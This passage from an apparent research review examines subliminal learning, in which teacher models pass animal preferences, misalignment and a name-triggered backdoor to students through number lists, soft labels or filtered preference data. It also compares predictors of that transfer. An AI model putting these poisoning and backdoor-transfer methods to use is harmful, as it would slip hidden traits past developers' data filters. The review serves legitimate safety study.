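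For most pairs of models, the researchers tried ten ways of training the teacher and between 30 and 56 ways of training the student. Many of these combinations transferred nothing, so an average could hide a real effect in the rest. For each pair of models and each animal, the researchers therefore counted *exceedances*, meaning the teacher's students that preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did.

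Even if the teacher's lists had no effect, about 10 out of 300 students would beat the best of 30 controls by luck. To estimate how many could do so, the researchers took all the runs that shared a pair of models and a student recipe, and picked one at random to count as the control. They repeated this 20,000 times. The "luck" column in the table gives the share of students beating the best control that only 5% of these shuffles surpassed.

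| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Luck | Median gain of those students, in points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Initialization, but not data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order, but not initialization | 16% | 4% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 2% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | | |
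| Same model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Initialization, but not corpus | 37% | 5% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Corpus, but not initialization | 48% | 6% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Neither | 37% | 5% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer does not require any one of these shared properties. But the median gains exclude students that failed to beat the controls. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither initialization nor data order, 81% of students failed, so the typical student probably gained little or nothing.

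The Pythia rows also mix four animals in different proportions, which distorts the medians. For dogs alone, the median was 49.0 points when teacher and student were the same model, 10.4 when they shared an initialization, 3.3 when they shared a data order and 5.6 when they shared neither. For lions, pairs that shared only the data order did not score clearly above chance.

The teachers' lists were also shorter than the controls' lists, because fine-tuning on short sentences taught the teachers to stop early. The median dog teacher wrote about two numbers per list, while the original model wrote about 13 before reaching the length limit. Training on very short lists might change a student in ways unrelated to dogs. In two cases where dog transfer between different models was large enough to check, no other animal gained more than 0.1 points, so short lists do not seem to make students favour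 animals in general. A control with lists of matching length would be a better test.

### Initialization and the finished checkpoint

The table cannot show exactly how much each shared property adds, because its rows cover different mixtures of animals and recipes. Tang and colleagues also compared pairs directly, using the same student recipes and counting all runs, including those with no transfer. For dogs in Pythia, same-model pairs gained on average 45.4 points more than pairs that shared neither initialization nor data order, and pairs that shared only an initialization gained 6.8 points more. Sharing only the data order made no detectable difference.

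A shared initialization therefore gives only about 15% of the advantage of a shared model. Two networks can start from the same random weights and still end up too different for most of a hidden trait to transfer. This agrees with the image-network experiments by Frankle and colleagues, in which copies with the same initial weights usually reached separate regions of low loss.

Tang and colleagues got an even clearer result when they retrained Pythia-160M from scratch. They used its original random weights, data order and version of the training software, but ran it on eight processors instead of 32. That changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences build up over training, so the rerun ended with different weights from the original. Transfer between the two was only about as strong as between models that shared an initialization but not a data order,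 and most of the same-model advantage disappeared.

The OLMo results are less clear about what matters besides the final weights. Pairs that shared a corpus did about one point better on average than pairs that shared an initialization, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Sharing an initialization had no detectable benefit. Same-model pairs did 8 to 9 points better than every other kind, although the comparison with same-corpus pairs involved only three pairs of models on each side, too few for a significant result.

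Transfer occurred in both directions between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. When the larger model taught the smaller one, 31% of students beat every control if teacher and student had seen their training data in the same order, compared with 11% if they had not. When the smaller model was the teacher, the difference between same and different data order was not significant.

Transfer between Pythia and OLMo also worked in both directions, despite their different architectures and corpora. But the two families split text into similar tokens, so this does not show what happens between families with very different vocabularies.

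### Soft labels

The same-model advantage disappears when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In these tests, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for an animal using roughly 8,000 synthetic documents that mention the animal's popularity in passing. In one document about an autumn festival, bear-shaped lanterns are a consistent favourite. The students then trained by on-policy distillation, continuing passages of ordinary text, and a filter removed any continuation that named an animal.

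The researchers used ten versions of Pythia-160M as both teachers and students. They tested all 100 teacher-student pairs for bears and lions, and a smaller set for four other animals. Every student had a stronger preference for the animal than its control did, and students did no better with a teacher built from their own base model than with one built from another.

A preference for bears also transferred between models of different sizes and families. This happened in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Pythia and AMD-OLMo-1B, and of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base model. AMD-OLMo-1B beat the same-model teacher by about 30 points when the student was Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. In five of the 13 pairs, the more effective teacher had a weaker preference for bears than the same-model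 teacher.

Soft labels reveal the trait more than number lists do, so this is weaker evidence against the importance of ancestry than it first appears. When the training signal excluded animal names, almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, although some remained within a single model.

Soft labels therefore seem to transfer a trait in two ways. Any student with matching tokens can learn from the words related to the trait, while the signal in the other tokens works better between closely related models. This is only a likely explanation, because the researchers tested few pairs and may have missed some words related to the animals. If it is right, choosing a teacher unrelated to the student would give a developer little protection when training on full probabilities.

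### The PolyPythia seeds

The PolyPythia models exist partly to separate the effects of random initial weights from those of data order. Three of the 160-million-parameter models, called the "weight-seed" models, should have the same data order as Pythia-160M but different initial weights. Tang and colleagues checked the released checkpoints and found that this is not the case.

At step 0, each model's weights differed from Pythia-160M's by about as much as independent random weights would. At step 1, they were identical to Pythia-160M's, so something had replaced them. The researchers then checked rows of the embedding matrix that no training text uses. Training only shrinks these rows, and in the finished models they were still almost exactly proportional to their step-1 values. The finished models were therefore trained from Pythia-160M's initial weights.

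The weight-seed models nevertheless ended training about as far from Pythia-160M as the models with a different data order. The optimizer seems to have retained information from the first gradient, which came from the discarded weights, and this was enough to make the runs diverge.

Comparing these three models therefore doesn't measure the effect of initialization. They started with the same random weights and only diverged later, so weak transfer between them could be mistaken for an effect of different initial weights. Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer among them than within Pythia-160M. For the row on shared data order in the table above, they used the rerun of Pythia-160M and two models of their own with different initial weights.

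They also found that the "data-seed" models do not have the same data orders as the "full-seed" models with matching numbers, although they should. Researchers who pair the two sets by number are therefore not holding the data order fixed. The full-seed models, which are meant to differ from Pythia-160M in both initial weights and data order, do start from different weights, so comparisons that only need unrelated models of the same architecture are unaffected.

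A smaller experiment in 2026 used five seeds of Pythia-410M that differ in both initial weights and data. The trait was a tendency to write about films, television and other entertainment. The experimenter gave the teacher this trait with a steering vector, then used the teacher to choose between two existing answers to each of 10,000 questions. The chosen answer was the one that steering made more likely relative to the other. The experimenter trained a student on the teacher's choices for each of the 25 teacher-student pairs.

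Transfer was not clearly stronger when teacher and student had the same seed. Two of the five seeds accounted for most of the transfer, and one teacher's choices worked better than the others' for every student. With one trait and five seeds, this is weak evidence about lineage in general. It also does not contradict the large same-model advantage that Tang and colleagues found, because the students here learned from ordinary English answers, not numbers.

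### Carriers with meaning

Ordinary language seems to carry traits between model families better than number lists do. Feng and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Shah and colleagues that supports this.

Preference data provides some of the best evidence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* applied the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to about 740,000 pairs of answers, with OLMo-2-1B as the scoring model. It selected 25,000 pairs using a prompt to be extremely sycophantic and another 25,000 using a prompt to be evil and harm people.

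They then trained OLMo-2-1B itself and four other models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Rnj-1. The intended trait was stronger after training on the selected pairs than after training on random pairs, including in models other than the one used to select the data. This fits the log-linear theory, although the selection method does not work on every dataset.

The researchers also searched for a system prompt under which a student model would best fit the selected data without any change to its weights. For almost every student, at least one search found a prompt that described the hidden trait. With Qwen, one search on the "evil" data produced a prompt about a powerful being whose only purpose is to spread misery. OLMo-2-1B had chosen those pairs, so the data must contain something about the trait that Qwen can also detect, even if a human reader would miss it.

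Data-poisoning experiments have likewise passed attitudes between model families through filtered prose. A reply to *subliminal learning across models*, which reports such results, suggests calling them "subtle generalization" and keeping the name "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models. The distinction is reasonable, because a student that learns from faint hints in prose may be doing something quite different from one that learns from numbers. But if subliminal learning is defined as staying within one model, no experiment could show it crossing to another. It seems more useful to report how well other models can detect the trait in the data and how much of it transfers.

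Students can also acquire a teacher's traits along with its skills in ordinary distillation. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students of harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers in six teacher–student pairs. The students trained on general knowledge and reasoning tasks. Their answers on ManagerBench, which tests trade-offs between safety and practical goals, generally shifted towards their teacher's. Two other safety tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, showed no consistent difference between the groups.

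The shift was weaker with teachers built on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and it varied more between students. Different lineage could explain this, but so could the teachers' strength or writing style. The researchers did not isolate the cause, so the result shows that a disposition can spread through useful training data, but not how much lineage matters.

### Misalignment

Most experiments with more serious traits have not varied ancestry. Askin and colleagues tested misalignment in detail, but their students always started from the same aligned model as the teacher. Their results show how much transfer can vary even when ancestry is fixed.

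In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions before training, while its misaligned teachers did so for 83.3% on average. Students trained on the teachers' replies to varied everyday prompts, with harmful replies filtered out, reached 57.6%. Students trained on the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems reached only 25.6%, although they saw six times as many examples. The type of training data affected the misalignment rate even though every teacher-student pair had the same ancestry.

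Askin and colleagues also varied the source of the text that the teacher scored. They trained a student to match a misaligned teacher's full probabilities on mathematics solutions. The student's misalignment rate was 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions, and still 21.8% when they were the correct solutions supplied with the problems.

In another test, with Qwen3-14B, one teacher had learned to give bad medical tutoring and another to write bad summaries about sport. A student trained on the medical teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers to 51.7% of questions when the sports teacher had written the text, and to 52.8% when the medical teacher had written it. A student trained on the sports teacher's probabilities for the medical teacher's text gave misaligned answers to only 12.8%. The student's behaviour depended mostly on which model supplied the probabilities, so a developer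 who uses soft labels should pay more attention to that model's lineage than to the lineage of the model that wrote the text.

The clearest test of whether misalignment transfers between different models uses the selected preference data, which is written in ordinary language. It is much less certain whether misalignment can pass between unrelated models through number lists, and how strongly. Results for animal preferences may not be a good guide, since a tendency to give harmful advice affects far more of a model's behaviour than a favourite animal does.

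### Whether transfer is possible and how large it is

The exceedance test had a different purpose from the original experiments that failed to show transfer. Tang and colleagues searched thousands of runs for any combination of teacher and student recipes that could produce transfer between unrelated models. A typical experiment uses one recipe and samples a limited number of answers from each student, so it can detect only a fairly large effect.

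Suppose training raises a student's probability of naming an animal from 1% to 1.8%, a gain equal to the median for successful Pythia students that shared neither initialization nor data order with their teacher. In 1,000 answers, the animal would appear about 18 times instead of 10, a difference that luck could produce. A researcher who counted those answers could reasonably report no transfer. Tang and colleagues could detect the gain because they read the probabilities directly and repeated the experiment many times. A report of no transfer therefore means little without an estimate of the smallest effect the experiment could have detected.

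The size of the effect also depends on when training stops. In Pythia, the average preference for dogs in same-model students peaked after between 3 and 10 passes through the data and then fell. In students from other base models, the average was still rising after 20 passes. An experiment that stops late will therefore show a smaller same-model advantage than one that stops early. But when Tang and colleagues gave the same lists to different students, the student from the teacher's base model stayed ahead at every measured step in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons.

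Tang and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to practical distillation. Most of their detailed experiments used a 160-million-parameter model without instruction tuning, and nearly all the traits were preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colours. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, transfer between different models still occurred even though training hardly affected language ability, so the damage cannot fully explain the transfer.

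Feng and colleagues found weak transfer from Qwen to Llama under conditions closer to practice, using chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A developer who trains a model on number lists from an unrelated teacher can expect much less transfer on average, but not necessarily none. A few unrelated pairs will also show far more transfer than the average, since the largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither initialization nor data order was 61.1 points.

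## What has predicted transfer in language models

A teacher model is much more likely to pass a trait to a student through number lists if the two share a base model. But this doesn't help compare two traits, or two teachers built from the same model. For those comparisons, the best predictors so far have measured how strongly the teacher shows the trait, or how easily the student's base model can be pushed towards it, rather than how alike the two networks are overall.

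### Steering vectors as a forecast

Blank and colleagues used the teacher's system prompt to forecast transfer. They ran the base model twice on requests for numbers, once with a prompt stating that it loves cats and once with a neutral prompt. They recorded the activations at the marker that opens the model's reply, subtracted the neutral-prompt activations from the cat-prompt ones, and averaged the differences over many requests to get a steering vector. They then removed the prompt, added the vector to the base model's activations and asked the model for its favourite animal.

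Researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B towards each of 16 animals and separately trained a student on each animal's number lists. The animals that the steered model named most often were generally the ones that students learned to prefer, with a rank correlation of 0.752. The steered model never named raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. The peacock preference took longer to transfer. Steering worked well for it, but the student had not learned it after two passes through the data. After ten passes, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model had. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed a similar pattern across traits.

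With only 16 animals, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.9. Steering can still distinguish cats from frogs, but CKA between the unprompted models cannot, because it is 1 for every animal.

There is also a good reason for the forecast to work. The vector comes from requests for numbers, but the test question is about animals, so if the vector changes the answer, whatever changed the teacher's numbers is linked to the trait inside that model. According to the theories of Li and colleagues and of Zhang and Chen, transfer depends on this kind of link.

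### Evidence that the vector causes transfer

Blank and colleagues also tested whether the vector is necessary and sufficient for transfer. To test necessity, they kept the teacher's cat prompt but removed the vector from its activations while it wrote numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference for cats. To test sufficiency, they gave the teacher no prompt and added the vector to its activations instead. Its students did acquire the preference.

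Similar tests on the student used a vector equal to the average difference between its activations and the base model's when both received a neutral prompt. Adding this vector to the base model's activations made it name cats more often. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the base model's values removed more than half of the student's preference for cats.

The paper calls both vectors "largely" necessary and sufficient, which is fair for the teacher's vector but slightly overstated for the student's. In a version of the experiment with a fine-tuned teacher, adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced only 58% of the student's preference, so something else must contribute to the rest.

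The researchers also steered teachers with random vectors. Students still learned to shift their activations in the teacher's direction, but acquired a recognisable trait only when the vector had a clear effect on behaviour. A similarity score can therefore rise during distillation without the student acquiring a trait that a tester would notice.

### One model's direction and another model's text

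Blank and colleagues also used these vectors to test how well Qwen and OLMo predict each other's text. They scored each vector by how much it lowered the loss:

improvement = (loss without the vector − loss with it) / loss without the vector

This is close to the comparison that log-linearity suggests, but it uses a vector instead of a system prompt. Within Qwen, the cat vector lowered the per-token loss on a cat-loving teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from the full prompt.

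Between Qwen and OLMo, the vectors did not help, which implies that number lists should not transfer traits between them. Blank and colleagues tested this by training each model on the other's lists for cats, dogs and tigers. In four of the six cases, the student named the animal less often than before training, and the largest gain was 1.3 percentage points. The results matched the prediction, but they cover only one pair of model families. The study also compared each student only with itself before training. Training on any numbers might make a model name dogs less often, which could hide a small amount of transfer.

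They found no transfer between different sizes of Qwen2.5 either. A 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the share of answers naming the cat by 65.7 percentage points in a student of its own size. In students of four other sizes, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 points. This counts against Brockers and colleagues' suggestion that traits could spread between sizes within a family, although it covers only one trait and one training recipe. Tang and colleagues, using many more runs, did detect transfer between two sizes of Pythia.

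### The teacher's own preference

Tang and colleagues tested whether steering predicts transfer better than a simpler measure, the strength of the teacher's own preference. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M with different settings to make 102 teachers that preferred dogs, then trained a student on each teacher's numbers, using the same recipe each time. They also extracted a steering vector from each teacher and measured how much it raised the untrained student's preference for dogs.

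| Predictor | Rank correlation with transfer | Extra variation explained beyond teacher's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's preference for dogs | 0.859 | – |
| Damage to teacher's general language ability | 0.855 | 3.3 points |
| Average length of teacher's number lists | −0.875 | 4.3 points |
| Effect of steering vector | 0.796 | 0.3 points |

The teacher's preference alone explained 73.8% of the variation in how the students ranked. After the researchers controlled for it, the correlation between steering and transfer was −0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero.

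The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Blank and colleagues compared different traits, while Tang and colleagues compared different teachers of the same trait. A model told to love frogs will presumably say that it does, so the teacher's preference may not explain why frogs transfer worse than cats. This is only a guess, because Blank and colleagues did not control for the teacher's preference. A developer choosing between teachers could measure their preferences, which takes fewer resources than steering and works about as well. The evidence for steering is better when the aim is to predict which traits will transfer.

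However, the teacher's preference is far from a complete predictor. Of the 102 teachers, 60 gave "dog" a probability above 99%, but their students' probabilities ranged from about 4% to 97%. The steering scores were also clustered near their maximum, so both measures may miss real differences between strong teachers.

In soft-label distillation, how a teacher acquired its preference also affected transfer. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements about bears from the end of each synthetic document to the beginning, the teacher's preference for bears stayed about the same, but transfer fell greatly. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened transfer.

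Predictions were also worse for students built on other models. When the same 102 teachers taught six relatives of Pythia-160M, all trained from the same initial weights, the teacher's preference explained between 12% and 44% of the variation. Including how well each teacher had worked on its own base model added at most 3.4 percentage points. Testing a teacher on a copy of its own base model therefore does little to predict which students built on related models it will affect most.

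### Teacher and student factors

Tang and colleagues got much better predictions by treating teaching and learning as separate abilities. They took 13 checkpoints from the later part of one model's pretraining and used each as the starting point for both teachers and students, which gave 169 combinations. They then fitted this formula:

transfer ≈ (teacher factor × student factor) + closeness correction

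Each checkpoint has one number for how well it passes on a preference and another for how readily it acquires one. Multiplying the teacher's first number by the student's second means that strong transfer requires both an effective teacher and a receptive student. The correction is c × exp(−d/L), where d is the number of training steps between the checkpoints, and c and L are fitted constants. When c is positive, the correction is largest for a checkpoint paired with itself.

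The formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in 13 such grids, which covered ten versions of Pythia-160M and four animals. The researchers calculated these figures on the same results they used to fit the formula, and a formula with this many adjustable numbers should fit fairly well. But it also explained 90% to 97% of the variation among combinations left out of the fitting. It worked about as well in three of four OLMo training runs, but explained only 70% of the held-out variation in the fourth.

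Without the closeness correction, the formula still explained 85% to 97% of the in-sample variation in Pythia. The correction is the only part of the formula that depends on how closely related the two checkpoints are, so relatedness adds fairly little here. But the checkpoints in a grid all come from the same training run and differ far less than a Qwen model and a Llama model do, so this isn't evidence that ancestry is unimportant in general.

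The factors come from measured transfers, so calculating them for a new model requires training some students. However, they seem to carry over between traits. In Pythia-160M, the student factors for any two of the four animals correlated at 0.91 or higher, and the teacher factors at 0.81 or higher. A developer might therefore be able to use a harmless preference to identify receptive checkpoints, though individual checkpoints can still behave differently for different traits.

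The numbers that a teacher writes may help predict transfer with less effort. Across eleven versions of Pythia-160M, transfer was stronger when teachers concentrated on fewer choices for the first number in a list. The rank correlation between transfer and the entropy of those choices, a measure of how spread out they are, was −0.77. Transfer usually fell to near the control level when the researchers assigned the same probabilities to different numbers, so concentration alone doesn't transmit the preference.

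### Why one score per pair is not enough

Suppose checkpoint A has a teacher factor of 0.9 and a student factor of 0.2, while checkpoint B has factors of 0.4 and 0.8. Ignoring the correction, which is the same in both directions, transfer from A to B is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and transfer from B to A is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. CKA and the loss barrier each give only one score for the pair, so the best prediction from either would be 0.40, which is off by 0.32 in each direction.

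Tang and colleagues found real cases nearly as lopsided as this, the most extreme of them in soft-label distillation between early and late checkpoints. In all 33 grids, a teacher from pretraining step 2,000 passed a preference for bears to students from step 8,000 or later. Teachers from those later checkpoints had a stronger preference than the early teacher, but passed almost none of it to a student from step 2,000.

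Transfer between finished models can also be asymmetric. One retrained version of Pythia-160M strongly influenced both the original and another retrained version through number lists, but acquired little from either. Between the two retrained versions, however, the direction with weaker transfer early in student training had stronger transfer later.

CKA and the loss barrier are symmetric, so neither can explain the direction of transfer, though they could still predict its average strength. Tang and colleagues also tried a symmetric rule in which transfer depends only on the less-trained of the two checkpoints. It explained 73% to 93% of the in-sample variation in Pythia. The product of factors did better in every grid, but the result shows that a symmetric measure could be useful within a training run if it reflected how far each checkpoint had developed.

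Stitching gives a different score in each direction. The obvious direction for predicting transfer is from the teacher's early layers into the student's late layers. In Bansal and colleagues' image networks, wide networks improved narrow ones, but narrow networks did not improve wide ones. If language models behave the same way, stitching in this direction would predict that large teachers influence small students more easily than small teachers influence large students.

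In soft-label distillation, Tang and colleagues found that their smallest model, Pythia-160M, passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters. Students built on Pythia-160M acquired little from any of those larger models. Stitching the student's early layers into the teacher would fit this result better than the reverse. But the pattern did not hold among the three largest models, and when students trained on number lists, average transfer between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M did not clearly differ by direction. Stitching needs a proper test before anyone uses it to predict the direction of transfer.

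There is little direct evidence on whether CKA, stitching or mode connectivity predicts transfer in language models. Neither Blank and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues included any of the three among the predictors they compared. Chauhan and Shah found a correlation of 0.98 between CKA and transfer, but in digit classifiers, and Okatan and colleagues used a very small transformer and five students. None of these studies tests the measures across many pairs of language models. A good test could use the ten versions of Pythia-160M that Tang and colleagues paired in every combination for soft-label distillation. Researchers would measure similarity before training and test whether it improves on predictions from separate teacher and student factors.

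### Skills that one vector does not reproduce

Steering may predict simple traits, such as a favourite animal, better than complicated ones. *Beyond Owls* tested letter counting and predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. Qwen3.6-35B could not have learned the second skill in pretraining. After training on the teacher's unrelated text and its probabilities for each word, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for a simple linear formula.

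The researchers then used labelled examples of each task to train the best single steering vector they could find. The vector explained 39% on ordinary test inputs for the random network, as much as the student did. Training had used only whole numbers, so they added 0.5 to every input and tested both again. The vector's score fell to 11%, while the student still explained 29%.

Letter counting gave a similar result. The vector reached 48.8% accuracy and the best student 59.8%. On texts with 11 to 15 occurrences of the target letter, more than in any of the teacher's training examples, the student's accuracy was 11.1% and the vector's was 0%.

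These students seem to have learned more than a fixed shift in their activations. But the researchers added the vector at only one layer and one position in the text. Blank and colleagues sometimes steered at every layer, so broader steering might reproduce more of what the students learned.

*Beyond Owls* also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French when a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the others. The paper did not test whether a steering vector could reproduce what these students learned. In a second version of the experiment, the teacher got the backdoor from a steering vector, so a conditional behaviour is not always too complex for a vector to produce.

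### Noise in the shared weights

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to most of the weight matrices of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, then used each noisy copy as the base for both teacher and student. The noise was 10% as large as the typical spread of the weights in Gemma and 15% in Llama, about the most the models could take while still following instructions.

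With noise added, the change in animal preferences was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the numbers carry the trait through accidental connections in the weights, because noise should have weakened transfer through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. This is plausible, but noise might also make a model easier to influence in general. If the gain comes from accidental connections that the teacher and student share, giving them different noise should remove it.

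This result is hard to predict from similarity. Transfer in Gemma nearly doubles, even though the teacher and student still share identical weights and CKA and the loss barrier therefore don't change.

Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with Blank and colleagues about what students of prompted teachers learn. When they steered the teacher with a cat vector, the student's activations shifted in that vector's direction, most strongly at the layer where they had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they acquired the preference at least as well as students of steered teachers.

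The two studies used different vectors, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs by asking the model about cats and subtracting its average response to questions about 55 animals. Blank and colleagues measured the change the prompt itself made to number requests. A prompted student could follow the second vector but not the first. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that one vector explains most of the effect.

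### Spread to related traits

A forecast for one trait can miss what the student learns, as Zhao and Zhong found with emerald and green. Nief and colleagues also noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. Nief and colleagues counted these answers as failures because only the teacher's animal qualified as a success.

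Tang and colleagues found much less spread to other animals in Pythia. Across 16 combinations of model and animal, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 5 to 61 percentage points, and no other animal they checked gained more than 1.7 points. However, they checked only ten common animals, and they fine-tuned their teachers to finish sentences with one particular word. That may produce a narrower preference than telling a chat model to think about wolves all the time.

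Steering could help predict this kind of spread, because researchers can add a vector to the base model and see every answer that becomes more likely. Researchers normally calculate CKA, stitching and the loss barrier without reference to any trait, so these measures can't distinguish a trait involving wolves from one involving wolverines.

### Adapters and optimizers

Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students through adapters of different ranks, where a higher rank allows more complicated changes to the weights. Transfer rose with rank and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect is an artefact of low-rank adapters.

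Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They identified a second condition for transfer, the use of an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. They attributed the failure of plain gradient descent to a small share of adapter weights with very large gradients, which dominate the updates and leave the weak signal for the trait with little effect.

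One of their own tests suggests that adaptive optimizers are not strictly necessary. They froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same scaling. The preference still transferred, so stopping a few weights from dominating seems to be enough.

Tang and colleagues tested both conditions in Pythia-160M with 10,000 number lists. With adapters, plain gradient descent transferred preferences for dogs and lions at least as well as AdamW, a common version of Adam, but only at a learning rate several hundred times higher. When they trained all the weights, AdamW produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates, while plain gradient descent produced some. These successful runs also damaged the students' general language ability, so they don't resemble ordinary fine-tuning.

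Feng and colleagues explain much of the remaining disagreement. Low ranks need higher learning rates, so using one rate for every rank makes low-rank adapters look worse than they are. When the researchers tuned the rate for each rank, low ranks transferred the preference well, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed much more data. Transfer therefore doesn't require adapters or Adam, but with 10,000 lists and typical settings, they can determine whether transfer is strong or absent.

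Different training recipes may also explain conflicting results for the same model. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. But when Hadley and Gultepe trained Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 lists from prompted teachers, with settings they had tuned for that purpose, the students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

Whether a trained student shows the teacher's trait also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one group of students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The rank-8 students named the wolf in 97.9% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. A forecast of transfer therefore has to specify the prompt people will use with the student, as well as the two models and the training recipe.

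## Experiments that change or bridge representations

Models with a common ancestor usually have similar representations, and they may also share whatever lets a trait pass from one to the other. Similarity could therefore correlate with transfer without causing it. To test for a causal effect, researchers can make one network's representations more like another's and see whether a behaviour transfers as well. They can also build a mapping between two models' activations, use it to transfer something trait-like, and test whether it still works in the second model.

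### Training a student to match its teacher's representations

Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, tried the first approach on image classifiers. The behaviour was robustness, the ability to recognise a picture despite noise, blur or other corruption. They trained the teacher on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. They trained the student separately, on a harder collection with different classes, and showed it only clean pictures. They then continued the student's training on its own clean pictures with this loss:

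loss = α × (task loss) + (1 − α) × (1 − CKA)

The task loss keeps the student accurate on its own classes. CKA compares one layer of the student with one layer of the teacher on the same batch of pictures, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α at 0.5, a task loss of 1.2 and a CKA of 0.4 give a total loss of 0.9. Raising CKA to 0.6 would lower the total to 0.8. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so training makes the student's representation of the pictures more like the teacher's.

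The test used four kinds of corruption that were new to both networks. The table shows how far the students closed the gap between their original accuracy and that of students trained directly on corrupted pictures. Each figure is an average over three architectures. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Teacher's pictures | Student's pictures | Gap closed with CKA loss | Gap closed by next-best method |
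|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 32.6% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 16.2% | 5.8% |

In the first row, accuracy over clean and corrupted pictures combined rose by about 4.5 percentage points. In the ICLR 2026 conference version, Pogoncheff and Beyeler report improvements of up to 18% over the next-best method. This figure is presumably relative, because the largest lead in the 2025 version's main comparison was 2.8 percentage points (24.1% against 21.3%). The students also lost 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures.

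Shared ancestry probably does not explain these gains, because the two networks were trained separately on different images. The method worked even when the student had 25 times as many parameters as its teacher. Training students to reproduce the teacher's activations at the same layers, through a trained linear map, helped much less. ResNet18 students on CIFAR-100 reached 52.0% accuracy with no transfer, 52.2% with this activation matching and 57.4% with the CKA loss. Perhaps the linear map absorbed most of the mismatch, as a stitching connector can, so the student changed little.

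The CKA loss uses the teacher's hidden activations rather than its outputs. A CIFAR-10 teacher sorts pictures into ten classes, so its outputs do not fit the task of a student with 100 classes. Nielsen and colleagues showed that a student trained only on a teacher's outputs can match them closely without adopting the teacher's representations.

The student's output layer also keeps training on labelled pictures, so it can adapt if the student learns a rotated copy of the teacher's geometry, which the untrained class head in the digit experiments by Brockers and colleagues could not do.

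### What made a good teacher

Because the researchers raised CKA on purpose, these results do not show whether CKA measured beforehand would have predicted which students gained most. Pogoncheff and Beyeler looked for predictors in a larger experiment with 144 teachers, which differed in architecture, training pictures and the corruptions they had seen. Each taught a ResNet50 student on each of three datasets, giving 432 pairs. The researchers measured three properties of each teacher's representations:

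- **Task relevance** is how accurately a linear probe on the teacher's activations classifies the student's pictures.
- **Complementary knowledge** is the share of pictures that this probe gets right and a probe on the student's own activations gets wrong.
- **Behavioural relevance** is how well the teacher's individual features still predict the class when the pictures are corrupted.

Together, the three explained 73.6% of the variation in success for students trained on CIFAR-10, 81.8% for TinyImageNet and 85.5% for CIFAR-100. Behavioural relevance alone explained more than half for each dataset. None of the three is a similarity score. Only complementary knowledge compares the two networks, and it measures a difference between them. The result is closer to what Tang and colleagues found in language models, where the strength of the teacher's preference was a good predictor.

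Some of the 85% of variation explained may come from separating teachers built on AlexNet, an old and weak architecture, from all the others. The AlexNet teachers did much worse at classifying both clean and corrupted pictures, and they often failed to help their students. Measuring behavioural relevance also requires corrupted versions of the student's pictures, so a developer has to know which behaviour to look for.

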